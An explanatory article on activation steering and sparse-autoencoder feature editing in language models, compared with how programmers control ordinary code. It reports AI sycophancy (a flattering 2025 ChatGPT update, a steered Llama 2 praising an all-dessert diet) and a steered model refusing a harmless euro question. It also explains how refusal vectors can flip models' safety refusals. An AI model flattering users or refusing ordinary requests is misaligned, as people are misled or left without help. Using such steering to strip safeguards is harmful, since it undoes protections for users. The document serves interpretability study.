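# Model Steering Tools: What They Control Inside Neural Networks, and How That Compares with Ordinary Software

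## What is model steering, and what kind of control does ordinary software give?

Model steering changes what a trained neural network does by altering numbers inside it, either values it computes while running or a small selection of the values it stores. It doesn't involve rewording the prompt or retraining the network. Nearly all the tools and tests concern language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the work comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how networks arrive at their outputs. Some companies now present steering as a way to get the kind of control programmers have over ordinary code. To judge that comparison, readers need to know something about how a language model works and understand fairly precisely what control over code means.

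### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, a language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes several hundred runs.

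The model turns its input into probabilities through a series of layers, each of which performs one stage of the calculation. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and the larger has 36. Each layer's calculation depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and the larger has 116.8 billion. Developers choose the training text and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they don't set the values by hand.

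Activations are a different set of numbers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token while it processes a text, so a new text brings new activations while the weights remain the same. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) sets out how the calculation begins in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model with 12 layers. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for the token and adds a second list of equal length that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running activation that each layer takes in and adds to. If $h_{l}$ stands for the residual stream after layer $l$, and $f_{l}$ for everything that layer calculates, then

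$$h_{l} = h_{l-1} + f_{l}(h_{l-1})$$

Part of each layer, called attention, also brings in information from earlier tokens. Without it, the model would treat every token in isolation. The rest of each layer works on one token at a time, and in gpt-oss-120b these parts hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream by one more table of weights, which gives a score $z_{i}$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

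$$p_{i} = \frac{e^{z_{i}}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_{j}}}$$

The residual stream is the usual place to steer because later layers calculate from it. A change made after layer 15 enters the input of layer 16 and carries through the later layers to the scores. The stream is also large. The 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have 24 to 80 layers, with 2,880 to 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. For gpt-oss-120b, 36 layers of 2,880 numbers make about 104,000 values per token, and none of them is labeled with what it represents.

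### Four places to control a model

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source toolkit from IBM, sorts methods of control by where they act. It writes the unaltered model as $p_{\theta}(x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $x$ is the prompt, the text the model receives.

Prompting controls a model by writing instructions or examples into its input, such as an instruction to ask for a receipt before approving any refund. This replaces the input $x$ with an altered text $\sigma(x)$, giving $p_{\theta}(\sigma(x))$, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

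Controlling a model through its weights means replacing $\theta$ with $\theta'$. The common method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand well-handled refund conversations. The change affects everyone who uses the new weights until someone restores the old file.

Control at the activations, $p_{\theta}^{h}(x)$, works through a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts the activations at a chosen layer, changes them and passes them on. The hook acts only while the model runs, and removing it restores the original model. The best-known change adds a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers usually obtain by comparing activations on contrasting examples. PASTA, a method in the toolkit, instead uses hooks to rescale attention so that chosen words in the prompt, such as an instruction, have more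 influence on the output.

Finally, a program can control the choice of output tokens, $d(p_{\theta})(x)$, after the model has computed their probabilities. It can rule out certain tokens, or generate several continuations and keep the one that scores best on some measure. Even in the simplest setting, the program must choose each token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

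Miehling and colleagues use "steering" for all four, and define it as "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". Much of the interpretability literature uses the word more narrowly, for changes to activations and their features, and sometimes for small direct edits to weights. In that narrower sense, prompting and fine-tuning are alternatives to steering. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether some concept is present. It leaves the activations unchanged, so it is neither steering nor an alternative to it.

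Not everyone can reach all four places. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally controls the prompt and a few output settings, and may have access to a fine-tuning service, but the activations stay on the provider's computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Users can run such a model on their own machines and insert whatever hooks they like. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, and OpenAI notes in the model card that it cannot revoke access to them after release, so people who want to remove the safeguards have the same freedom.

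### What a refund rule can do

Suppose that a shop's billing program contains a rule that blocks refunds above 500 dollars. In code it takes one line:

`if refund > 500: block(refund)`

An engineer can read this line and know what it does. She can test it with a refund of 500 dollars, which should pass, and one of 501, which should not. Because she can see that the line contains a single comparison, she knows it will treat a refund of 730 dollars the same way as one of 501. If she couldn't read the code, she would know only how it handles the two amounts she tested.

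If a clerk enters the refund of 501 dollars on Monday and again on Tuesday, the program blocks it both times. This is *repeatability*, which means that the same input and settings give the same output every time. The input includes everything the program reads, so if the rule first converted foreign currency, the day's exchange rate would be part of the input.

Now the owner wants to lower the limit to 300 dollars. Before anyone runs the program, the engineer can work out that a refund of 400 dollars, which used to pass, will fail, and that the results for refunds of 200 and 600 dollars won't change. Knowing the effect of a change in advance is called *predictability*. She can also expect the invoices, sales tax and delivery dates to stay the same, because none of that code uses the limit. A change has *locality* if it affects only what it was meant to affect.

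*Composition* means that two changes that work separately also work together. Suppose the owner then asks for another rule, that a refund more than 90 days after the purchase needs a manager's signature. A small refund after 100 days now waits for the signature, and a 600-dollar refund after ten days still fails because it is over the limit. When a 600-dollar refund is requested after 100 days, both rules apply, and the program blocks the payment even if a manager signs.

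If every refund must pass the rule before money leaves the business, the engineer can show that no refund above the limit will go out, whatever the customer writes in the complaint form. This is a *guarantee*, a proof or an enforced rule that some output cannot occur. A low measured failure rate is weaker than a guarantee. If 10,000 trial refunds produced no failures, the engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if live refunds resemble the trial ones. A shop with a million refunds a year could still see up to about 300 failures.

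Some weeks later, the program refuses a refund of 280 dollars and the customer complains. An engineer uses the log to find the line that sets the limit, sees in the version history that a colleague changed it from 300 to 250 last Thursday, and restores the old number with one command. This is an example of *traceability*, which means that an engineer can follow a behaviour back to the component that caused it, and can record a change and undo it.

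Real billing programs don't fully match this description. The limit may apply to each payment rather than each customer, so someone owed 800 dollars can collect it in two payments of 400. An older part of the program may issue store credit without running the check. Two rules that are each correct can produce wrong results together, for example when a later feature splits large refunds into instalments before the program applies the limit. Programs that depend on timing or on several computers at once can behave differently when given the same input. The standard is therefore roughly what an engineer can reasonably expect from software, together with a known way of finding out what went wrong when it fails to meet those expectations.

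### A request without a specification

Suppose instead that the shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the owner wants it to be more cautious about refunds. This request has no equivalent of the number 500, so no pair of inputs marks the point at which the answer has to change. More caution could mean approving fewer refunds, asking for a receipt first, or passing more cases to a member of staff, and two managers reading the same conversation might disagree about whether the model had been cautious enough. To test whether the model is more cautious, somebody must collect conversations, decide what a cautious reply to each would look like, and measure the rate at which the model gives one.

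Some of this vagueness comes from the request rather than the machine. The owner would have much the same difficulty after giving a new employee the same instruction, and companies use language models partly for work whose rules nobody could write out.

Steering methods also have a number to adjust, but it isn't in a familiar unit such as dollars. When Miehling and colleagues applied PASTA to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, they tried six strengths between 5 and 30 on a task that required the model to follow explicit instructions. Strengths of roughly 10 to 15 worked best. Above that range, the answers got worse and the model was less likely to follow the instructions that PASTA was meant to emphasise. The experimenters found this range by testing, whereas the shop's engineer knew what 500 meant before she typed it.

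### The ambition to edit models like code

Several interpretability companies want to give developers of neural networks the kind of control that programmers have over ordinary software. Goodfire, an American start-up, makes the comparison most explicitly. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, its chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that people who build an application must be able to understand, edit and debug it, and that developers of neural networks can hardly do any of these. His example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but they couldn't trace the impression to a cause, and only users' reports revealed the extent of the problem. Ho wants equivalents of two tools that programmers already have. One would show what changed between two versions of a model, as programmers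 can list the lines that changed between two versions of a file. The other would trace a faulty output back to the parts of the model and the training data behind it.

The company's advertising is bolder. The page for its product Silico is titled *Build AI models the way you write software*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announces a $150 million funding round, lists the ability "to specify exactly how AI behaves, with precision" as part of the company's mission. There seems to be demand for this kind of control. According to Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*, Ho observed in 2025 that many people in business regard an AI model as just another piece of software that somebody can reprogram when it gives a wrong answer.

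In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist Tom McGrath describes two extremes: a developer who knows how to write the program, and one who accepts any learned procedure that gives the right outputs on the training examples. He places the company's work in the wide range between them, where people want to specify more than inputs and outputs but will accept less than complete control. The request for caution about refunds falls in that range.

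Guide Labs, a rival, has the same goal but rejects the method. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that attempts to reverse-engineer finished models have produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. His company therefore trains models with human-readable concepts built into their structure from the start. SiliconANGLE reported that Resect AI is working on open-source tools that would let businesses inspect, audit and modify what happens inside a language model.

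The people who state these ambitions often acknowledge that they are far from achieving them. Ho told Fast Company in 2025 that intervention inside models "remains crude and at a high level and not precise". McGrath wrote a year later that broad traits such as caution or verbosity are relatively easy to detect and shape with current tools, but that specifying arbitrary complex behaviour remains a long-term goal.

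Researchers disagree about how well they can do even the first step, reading what a network's neurons mean. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, examined a random sample of 500 neurons, the small computing units inside a layer, from the early model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can ever guarantee that such readings are complete, because a neuron with a harmless meaning by itself may do something quite different in combination with another.

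## How does adding a direction to a model's activations change its output?

An engineer can steer a model without knowing what its neurons mean. If the shop owner wants more caution about refunds, the engineer records the model's activations while it processes two sets of example replies, one cautious and one not. Subtracting the average activations for the second set from the average for the first gives a direction. A hook then adds some multiple of that direction to the activations while the model answers customers. The procedure takes little compute because it involves running the model but not training it. Most of the work goes into choosing the examples, where to add the direction, and how much of it to add.

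### From examples to a steering vector

The engineer might write 100 refund requests and give each one two replies. In one reply the shop asks for a receipt and checks the purchase date, and in the other it approves the refund at once. She runs the model on all 200 texts and saves the activation at a single layer, say layer 15, for a single token, often the last. She averages the 100 activations from the cautious replies, number by number, does the same for the other 100, and subtracts the second average from the first:

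$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} h(x)$$

Here $D^{+}$ is the set of cautious examples, $D^{-}$ is the other set, and $h(x)$ is the saved activation for text $x$. Both sets contain the same requests, so most of what the activations hold about refunds in general, or about one customer's broken kettle, appears in both averages and cancels. The remainder, $v$, is the steering vector. When the model later answers a real customer, the hook replaces the activation $h$ at layer 15 with

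$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way, towards less caution. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, use these two formulas to control refusal, with refusals as the positive examples and compliant answers as the negative ones.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal. With the vector added at strength 2, the model called the plan a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned the sugar and fat.

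### An example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that the first number stands for caution and the second for formality. The cautious replies have an average activation of (3, 1) and the others have an average of (1, 0), so

$$v = (3,1) - (1,0) = (2,1)$$

Now the model is answering a customer, and its activation is (1, 2). The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along the direction $v$, and is calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. It is 7 for the average cautious reply, 2 for the average incautious reply and 4 for the current activation.

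| Strength $\alpha$ | New state $h'$ | $h' \cdot v$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 4 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2.5) | 6.5 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 14 |

A strength of 0.5 brings the state close to that of a typical cautious reply. A strength of 2 puts it twice as far along the direction as the average cautious example.

Formality has also risen, from 2 to 2.5 or 4, although the owner didn't ask for that. The cautious examples happened to be more formal, and the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. The engineer could rewrite the examples until both sets were equally formal, which would give $v = (2, 0)$. But in an activation of 2,880 unlabelled numbers, she can only balance the differences she thinks of.

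### From the activation to the words

If the hook acted after the last layer, the effect on the output would be easy to calculate. The model computes the score of token $i$ as $u_{i} \cdot h$, where $u_{i}$ is that token's row in the final table of weights (many models rescale $h$ first, which complicates this slightly). Steering would change the score to

$$z_{i}' = z_{i} + \alpha \, (u_{i} \cdot v)$$

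Each token's score would shift by the same amount in every conversation, and the engineer could compute the shifts before running anything. She can't do that with the hook at layer 15 of a 36-layer model, because another 21 layers calculate from the altered stream, and doubling $v$ doesn't generally double their response. A changed token in the reply also becomes part of the text from which the model produces the rest. She has to run the model and read the output to learn the effect.

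Still, adding a direction often changes the output in the intended way. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for a blank text from those for the word "weddings" and added the result to the activations inside GPT-2-XL. They then compared token probabilities with and without steering over about 500,000 tokens of web text. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. A smaller group of tokens became less likely, by smaller amounts, and had no obvious theme.

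### What the user has to choose

The formulas leave open the layer, the token positions, the strength and the examples. In practice people settle most of these by trial.

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. When they plotted activations for opposite answers, the two groups began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the network, and for refusal they did so abruptly at layer 10. They suggest this as a reason for the result, since a vector from an earlier layer would contain little about refusal. The wedding vector, by contrast, already worked at the first layer of GPT-2-XL. It was most effective at layer 6, where over 90 per cent of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, against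 about 2 per cent without steering. A topic that a single word can name may be available to the model at an earlier layer than a habit like refusing, but these results come from different models and different tests.

Researchers differ even more on which token positions to change. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Bodin and colleagues also include the last token of the prompt, while *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) applies the change only to the prompt's tokens. That change can still influence everything the model writes afterwards through attention.

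The effect of a given strength depends on the length of $v$, which is about 2.24 in the example, so $\alpha = 2$ moves the state by about 4.5. Many researchers first divide $v$ by its length, so that $\alpha = 2$ moves the state by exactly 2. You can't tell from either number how cautious the replies will be. In *AxBench*, a set of tests for steering methods on two small Gemma models from Google, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generate replies at 14 strengths for every concept. Another language model rates the replies to half of the test instructions, and the researchers then test the best-rated strength on the other half.

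If the strength is too low, the output may not change in any way a customer would notice. For example, if the program always picks the most probable token and "Certainly" leads "Could" by a wide margin, a small shift in the scores leaves "Certainly" in front. Raising the strength too far makes the text worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range because both human readers and GPT-4 judged the answers worse at larger values. In the AxBench tests, every increase in strength made the replies less relevant to the instruction. The intended concept became more prominent at first, but in the earlier layers it faded as the strength kept rising. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and likewise found that the side effects generally grow with the intended effect.

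A plausible explanation is that a very large addition gives the later layers an input unlike anything they processed in training. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) guards against this by capping how far the activation may lie along $v$ and rescaling the steered activation to its original length. In the example, however, rescaling would shrink (5, 4) to about (1.7, 1.4). Steering had raised formality from 2 to 4, but rescaling would reduce it to about 1.4, below where it started.

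The last choice is which examples to use. Panickssery and colleagues use pairs that differ only in the answer letter. Each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question, followed once by "A" and once by "B", and they record the activation at that letter. The activations also depend on the letter itself, so if "A" were always the sycophantic answer, the vector would include the difference between the letters as well as the difference between the behaviours. For behaviours with no clear opposite, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text. The source of the examples also matters. Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors from seven collections of safety data, using the same layer, procedure and number of examples for each, and some of the vectors could reverse the model's response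 to many more prompts than others.

### Removing a direction

An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour can use a negative strength, but this subtracts the same amount from every activation, whether or not the behaviour is present. Projection subtracts only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v} \, v$$

For the state (1, 2), $h \cdot v$ is 4 and $v \cdot v$ is 5, so the hook subtracts 0.8 times (2, 1). The result is (−0.6, 1.2), whose dot product with $v$ is zero. Formality also changes again, this time decreasing. Zero is an odd target, because the incautious replies, in which the shop approved every refund immediately, had an average dot product of 2. The projected state therefore contains less of the direction than the average incautious reply.

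Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a version that acts only when $h \cdot v$ is positive:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0, \, h \cdot v)}{v \cdot v} \, v$$

For the state (−1, 1), $h \cdot v$ is −1. Plain projection would move this state to (−0.6, 1.2) and make the model slightly more cautious, the opposite of what the engineer wanted. The second formula leaves the state unchanged.

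### Where the method came from

The earliest steering vectors for language models were found through training. Turner and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2020, in which a separate classifier pushed the activations towards a chosen attribute, and to a 2022 method that searched for a new vector for each sentence. In 2023 they showed that a vector could be found without a search, by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They called this method activation addition. When this difference was added to its activations, GPT-2-XL continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

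Later the same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made such methods part of a wider programme of reading a concept from the activations and then controlling it. They inserted texts into a template containing a question about how much of a concept the text contains, recorded the activations, and extracted the main axis along which these differed. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still uses the name and describes the field in terms of those two steps. Panickssery and colleagues criticised activation addition because it worked for some behaviours and prompts but not others. They replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, so that incidental differences in wording would average out, and named the result contrastive activation addition. This is essentially the method in the shop example.

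### Learning the direction from the output

Difference of means does not use the steered model's output. The engineer measures how activations differ between existing texts and assumes that adding a vector in that direction will make the model write more such texts. Many researchers have since returned to training the vector. They add a trial vector, run the model, and compute the probability of a desired response. They then keep the model's weights fixed and adjust each number in the vector to raise that probability, using gradient descent, the procedure that also trains a network's weights.

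Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one direction $w$ both to detect a concept and to produce it. It detects the concept by scoring each token's activation $h$ as $\max(0, h \cdot w)$. During training, the method adds $w$ multiplied by the average of the highest scores in the text, and a penalty pushes the other scores towards zero. After training, a user applies $w$ like any other vector, as $h + \alpha w$. AxBench combines ratings for concept, relevance and fluency into one score from 0 to 2, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 on this score, and difference of means averaged 0.239.

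Wu and colleagues suggest that learning to detect and steer together may be the key to further progress, but there is some evidence against this. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a vector on the same data without the detection part. It scored 0.504 and 0.633 at one layer of each of the two Gemma models, where ReFT-r1 had scored 0.509 and 0.630, so training on the output was apparently enough to match ReFT-r1. But a plain trained vector in the AxBench experiments averaged only 0.026, so a good deal must depend on how the training is set up.

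RePS, the method in *Improved Representation Steering*, starts from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Its designers point out that the desired response is often something the model would almost never write, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They therefore train the vector to increase

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^{c}|} \log p(y^{c} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x)$$

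where $y^{c}$ is the response with the concept, $y$ is the ordinary one, the bars denote length in tokens, and both probabilities come from the steered model. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows as $y^{c}$ becomes less probable than $y$ in the unsteered model, so training puts more effort into unlikely responses. A second term rewards the ordinary response when the hook removes the direction by projection, which prepares the same vector for suppression. RePS also draws a new strength at random during training, because users will vary the strength later. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the strength together with the direction, which could spare the user much of the search.

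In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, trained methods tended to produce the intended behaviour with fewer side effects than untrained ones. But they take more preparation, and someone has to supply the responses that the vector is meant to make more likely.

### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse tends to make it refuse everything. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added one to a small Qwen model, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy, CAST, adds the vector only if a test on the activations succeeds:

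$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \, \mathrm{proj}_{c}\,h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition vector $c$ comes from contrasting two kinds of prompt, here 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones. $\mathrm{proj}_{c}\,h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The test compares this similarity, a measure of how closely the activation lines up with $c$, with the threshold $\theta$. A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold and whether similarities above or below it count as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the test uses layer 7, and similarities *below* 0.048 count as harmful.

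This has the same form as the shop's refund rule, and Lee and colleagues write their conditions in much the same way, for example that the model should refuse if the input is about hate speech or adult content. Comparing the similarity with $\theta$ is as exact as comparing an amount with 500 dollars, but the similarity is only an estimate of whether a request is harmful. Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3 per cent of 450 harmful test prompts before steering and 83.3 per cent with CAST, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. This is much better than refusing everything, but the model still doesn't refuse about one in six harmful requests.

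One rule can combine several conditions with "or". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen subject, such as health, and this works best when that subject is very distinct from the others. Lee and colleagues also tried adding refusal for some subjects while removing it for others, and found that the rules can conflict and weaken the intended refusals.

The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering as a prompt gets further from the examples, and switches it off once the prompt is further away than any reference case. It also steers less if the activation already shows the desired behaviour.

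### A separate strength for every token

Heyman and Vandeputte studied steering strength by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model answer with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A steering vector with a constant strength changes the activations by the same amount at every token, including those where the instruction would barely change them.

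Their method, PSR (Prompt Steering Replacement), computes a strength for each token from the activation at that token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \lambda(h) \, v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0, \; h \cdot w + b)$$

Training sets the direction $v$, a second vector $w$ and the number $b$, usually by making the steered activations match those the instruction produces. In the two-dimensional example, let $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. The state (1, 2) gets a strength of 0.5 and moves to (2, 2.5). A token whose state is (0, 2) gets a strength of zero, so its state does not change.

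The gate helped most when the hook acted at a single layer. On three personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, with coherence held at the level that prompting achieved, constant steering scored 57.4 out of 100 and PSR scored 66.8. When the researchers steered at all layers, constant steering did slightly better than PSR in this model (95.8 against 92.5) and slightly worse in two others. Heyman and Vandeputte think that later layers can move a constant push to the tokens where it belongs. Their method also assumes that an instruction acts along a single direction. This seems false for several kinds of formatting instruction, because training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones.

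Other gates act on smaller units or use different signals. *GAPS* (2026) gives each number in the activation its own gate, which could raise caution in the example and leave formality at 2 if the second coordinate held only formality. Some of the gates in *Right Token, Right Time* depend on how uncertain the model is about the next token. The hook acts halfway through the calculation, before the probabilities for that token exist, so these gates must use the uncertainty from the previous step.

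### Producing a vector from a written description

All of these methods need examples for each new behaviour. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a written description into a steering vector. Given the description "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and a user's request to explain how to sort lists of numbers, the hypernetwork computes a vector for that combination, and the hook adds it to the main model's activations. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the main model without its last layers. Training adjusts only the copy, until its vectors make the main model write the expected responses.

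Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a network that produces a steering vector from a description. They tested them with the smaller Gemma model on descriptions absent from the training data, using the AxBench scale from 0 to 2. The version that received only the description scored 0.373, the one that also received the user's prompt as text scored 0.480, and the one that received the main model's activations on that prompt scored 0.608. The best version scored 0.742 on descriptions it had been trained on. A vector therefore works better when the network can fit it to the individual prompt, but the owner then no longer has one fixed vector to test and keep.

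Training used about 16,000 machine-written descriptions of the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate concepts. The score on new descriptions rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training descriptions grew by the same factor. Sun and colleagues count their reliance on these descriptions as a limitation, since the quality of their data depends on how well they describe the features.

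## How are individual features found and edited?

The steering vector in the shop example raised formality along with caution, and the engineer would need new examples to steer each other behaviour. Researchers wanted to split activations into many separate concepts without choosing them beforehand, so that an engineer could change caution but not formality.

A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers associate with one concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how researchers hoped to find single neurons for concepts such as cats, but discovered that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded to several unrelated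 subjects. The researchers got clearer units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Splitting an activation and rebuilding it

The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ and computes one value for every feature in the dictionary:

$$a_{i} = \max(0, \; w_{i} \cdot h + b_{i})$$

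Training sets the weights $w_{i}$ and the number $b_{i}$. The formula turns every negative result into zero, and after training most features have a value of zero for any given token. A feature fires when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i} a_{i} d_{i}$$

Here $d_{i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of numbers as long as $h$ itself, and $b$ is a fixed starting point. To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and adjust the autoencoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

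$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^{2} + \lambda \sum_{i} a_{i} \lVert d_{i} \rVert$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy, measured as the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which favours using few features for each activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length $\lVert d_{i} \rVert$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values small and the directions long. Some later designs, known as TopK, have no such penalty and keep only the largest values for each token.

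In the two-dimensional example, the state is (1, 2), with one feature for caution, in the direction (1, 0), and one for formality, in the direction (0, 1). If $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.2, feature values of 1 and 2 rebuild the state perfectly, with a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Values of 0.9 and 1.9 give a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.56, for a lower loss of 0.58. Training minimizes the loss, so it leads to the slightly inaccurate values. The missing part of the state, (0.1, 0.1), is the reconstruction error.

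In a real model the error is much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, so the autoencoders missed up to 35 per cent.

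### What a feature's label describes

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it has its highest values, and a person or another language model describes what these have in common. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text data. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated how well about 1,000 examples matched the label, and those with high feature values matched consistently. The feature was also active, at lower values, on other San Francisco landmarks.

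A label that fits the first few examples may still be wrong. Another feature seemed to detect typing errors because it fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. But it didn't fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it did fire on a division by zero, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. They found it harder to measure whether a feature fires *every* time its concept occurs, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. Astral Codex Ten reports that features have often looked vaguer than their labels on closer inspection. One that seemed to mean "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

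All of this evidence concerns when a feature fires, so Templeton and colleagues separately tested what the model does when a feature is changed. For the code-error feature, the effects matched the label. When they set it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault.

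### Raising, clamping and removing

An engineer who has chosen a feature can edit it in three ways. She can raise it by an amount $s$:

$$h' = h + s \, d_{i}$$

This is the same calculation as adding a steering vector, and only the source of the direction is different. The feature's value still varies with the text, but from a higher starting point. Clamping instead holds the feature at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input, so the hook has to take account of the value already there:

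$$h' = h + (c - a_{i}) \, d_{i}$$

Removing a feature means clamping it to zero:

$$h' = h - a_{i} \, d_{i}$$

Where the feature isn't firing, removal changes nothing, unlike steering with a negative strength.

These formulas start from the real activation, so they keep the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat{h}$. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a version that loses it. They increase the chosen feature's value by $s$ times the largest feature value at that point, $a_{\max}$, run the edited list of values through the decoder, and put the result in place of the activation:

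$$h' = \hat{h} + s \, a_{\max} \, d_{i} = h - e + s \, a_{\max} \, d_{i}$$

In this version, the hook changes the activation even when $s$ is zero. The table shows each edit applied to the caution feature in the state (1, 2).

| Edit to caution | New feature value | State with error kept | State with error lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | (1, 2) | (0.9, 1.9) |
| Raise by 1 | 1.9 | (2, 2) | (1.9, 1.9) |
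| Clamp to 3 | 3 | (3.1, 2) | (3, 1.9) |
| Remove | 0 | (0.1, 2) | (0, 1.9) |

When the hook keeps the error, formality stays at exactly 2, which the owner wanted and the steering vector didn't achieve. But removal leaves 0.1 of caution, because some of the caution was in the error. Dropping the error removes that remainder, along with everything else the dictionary failed to capture. If the dictionary misses a third of the variance, that could include a lot of information unrelated to caution.

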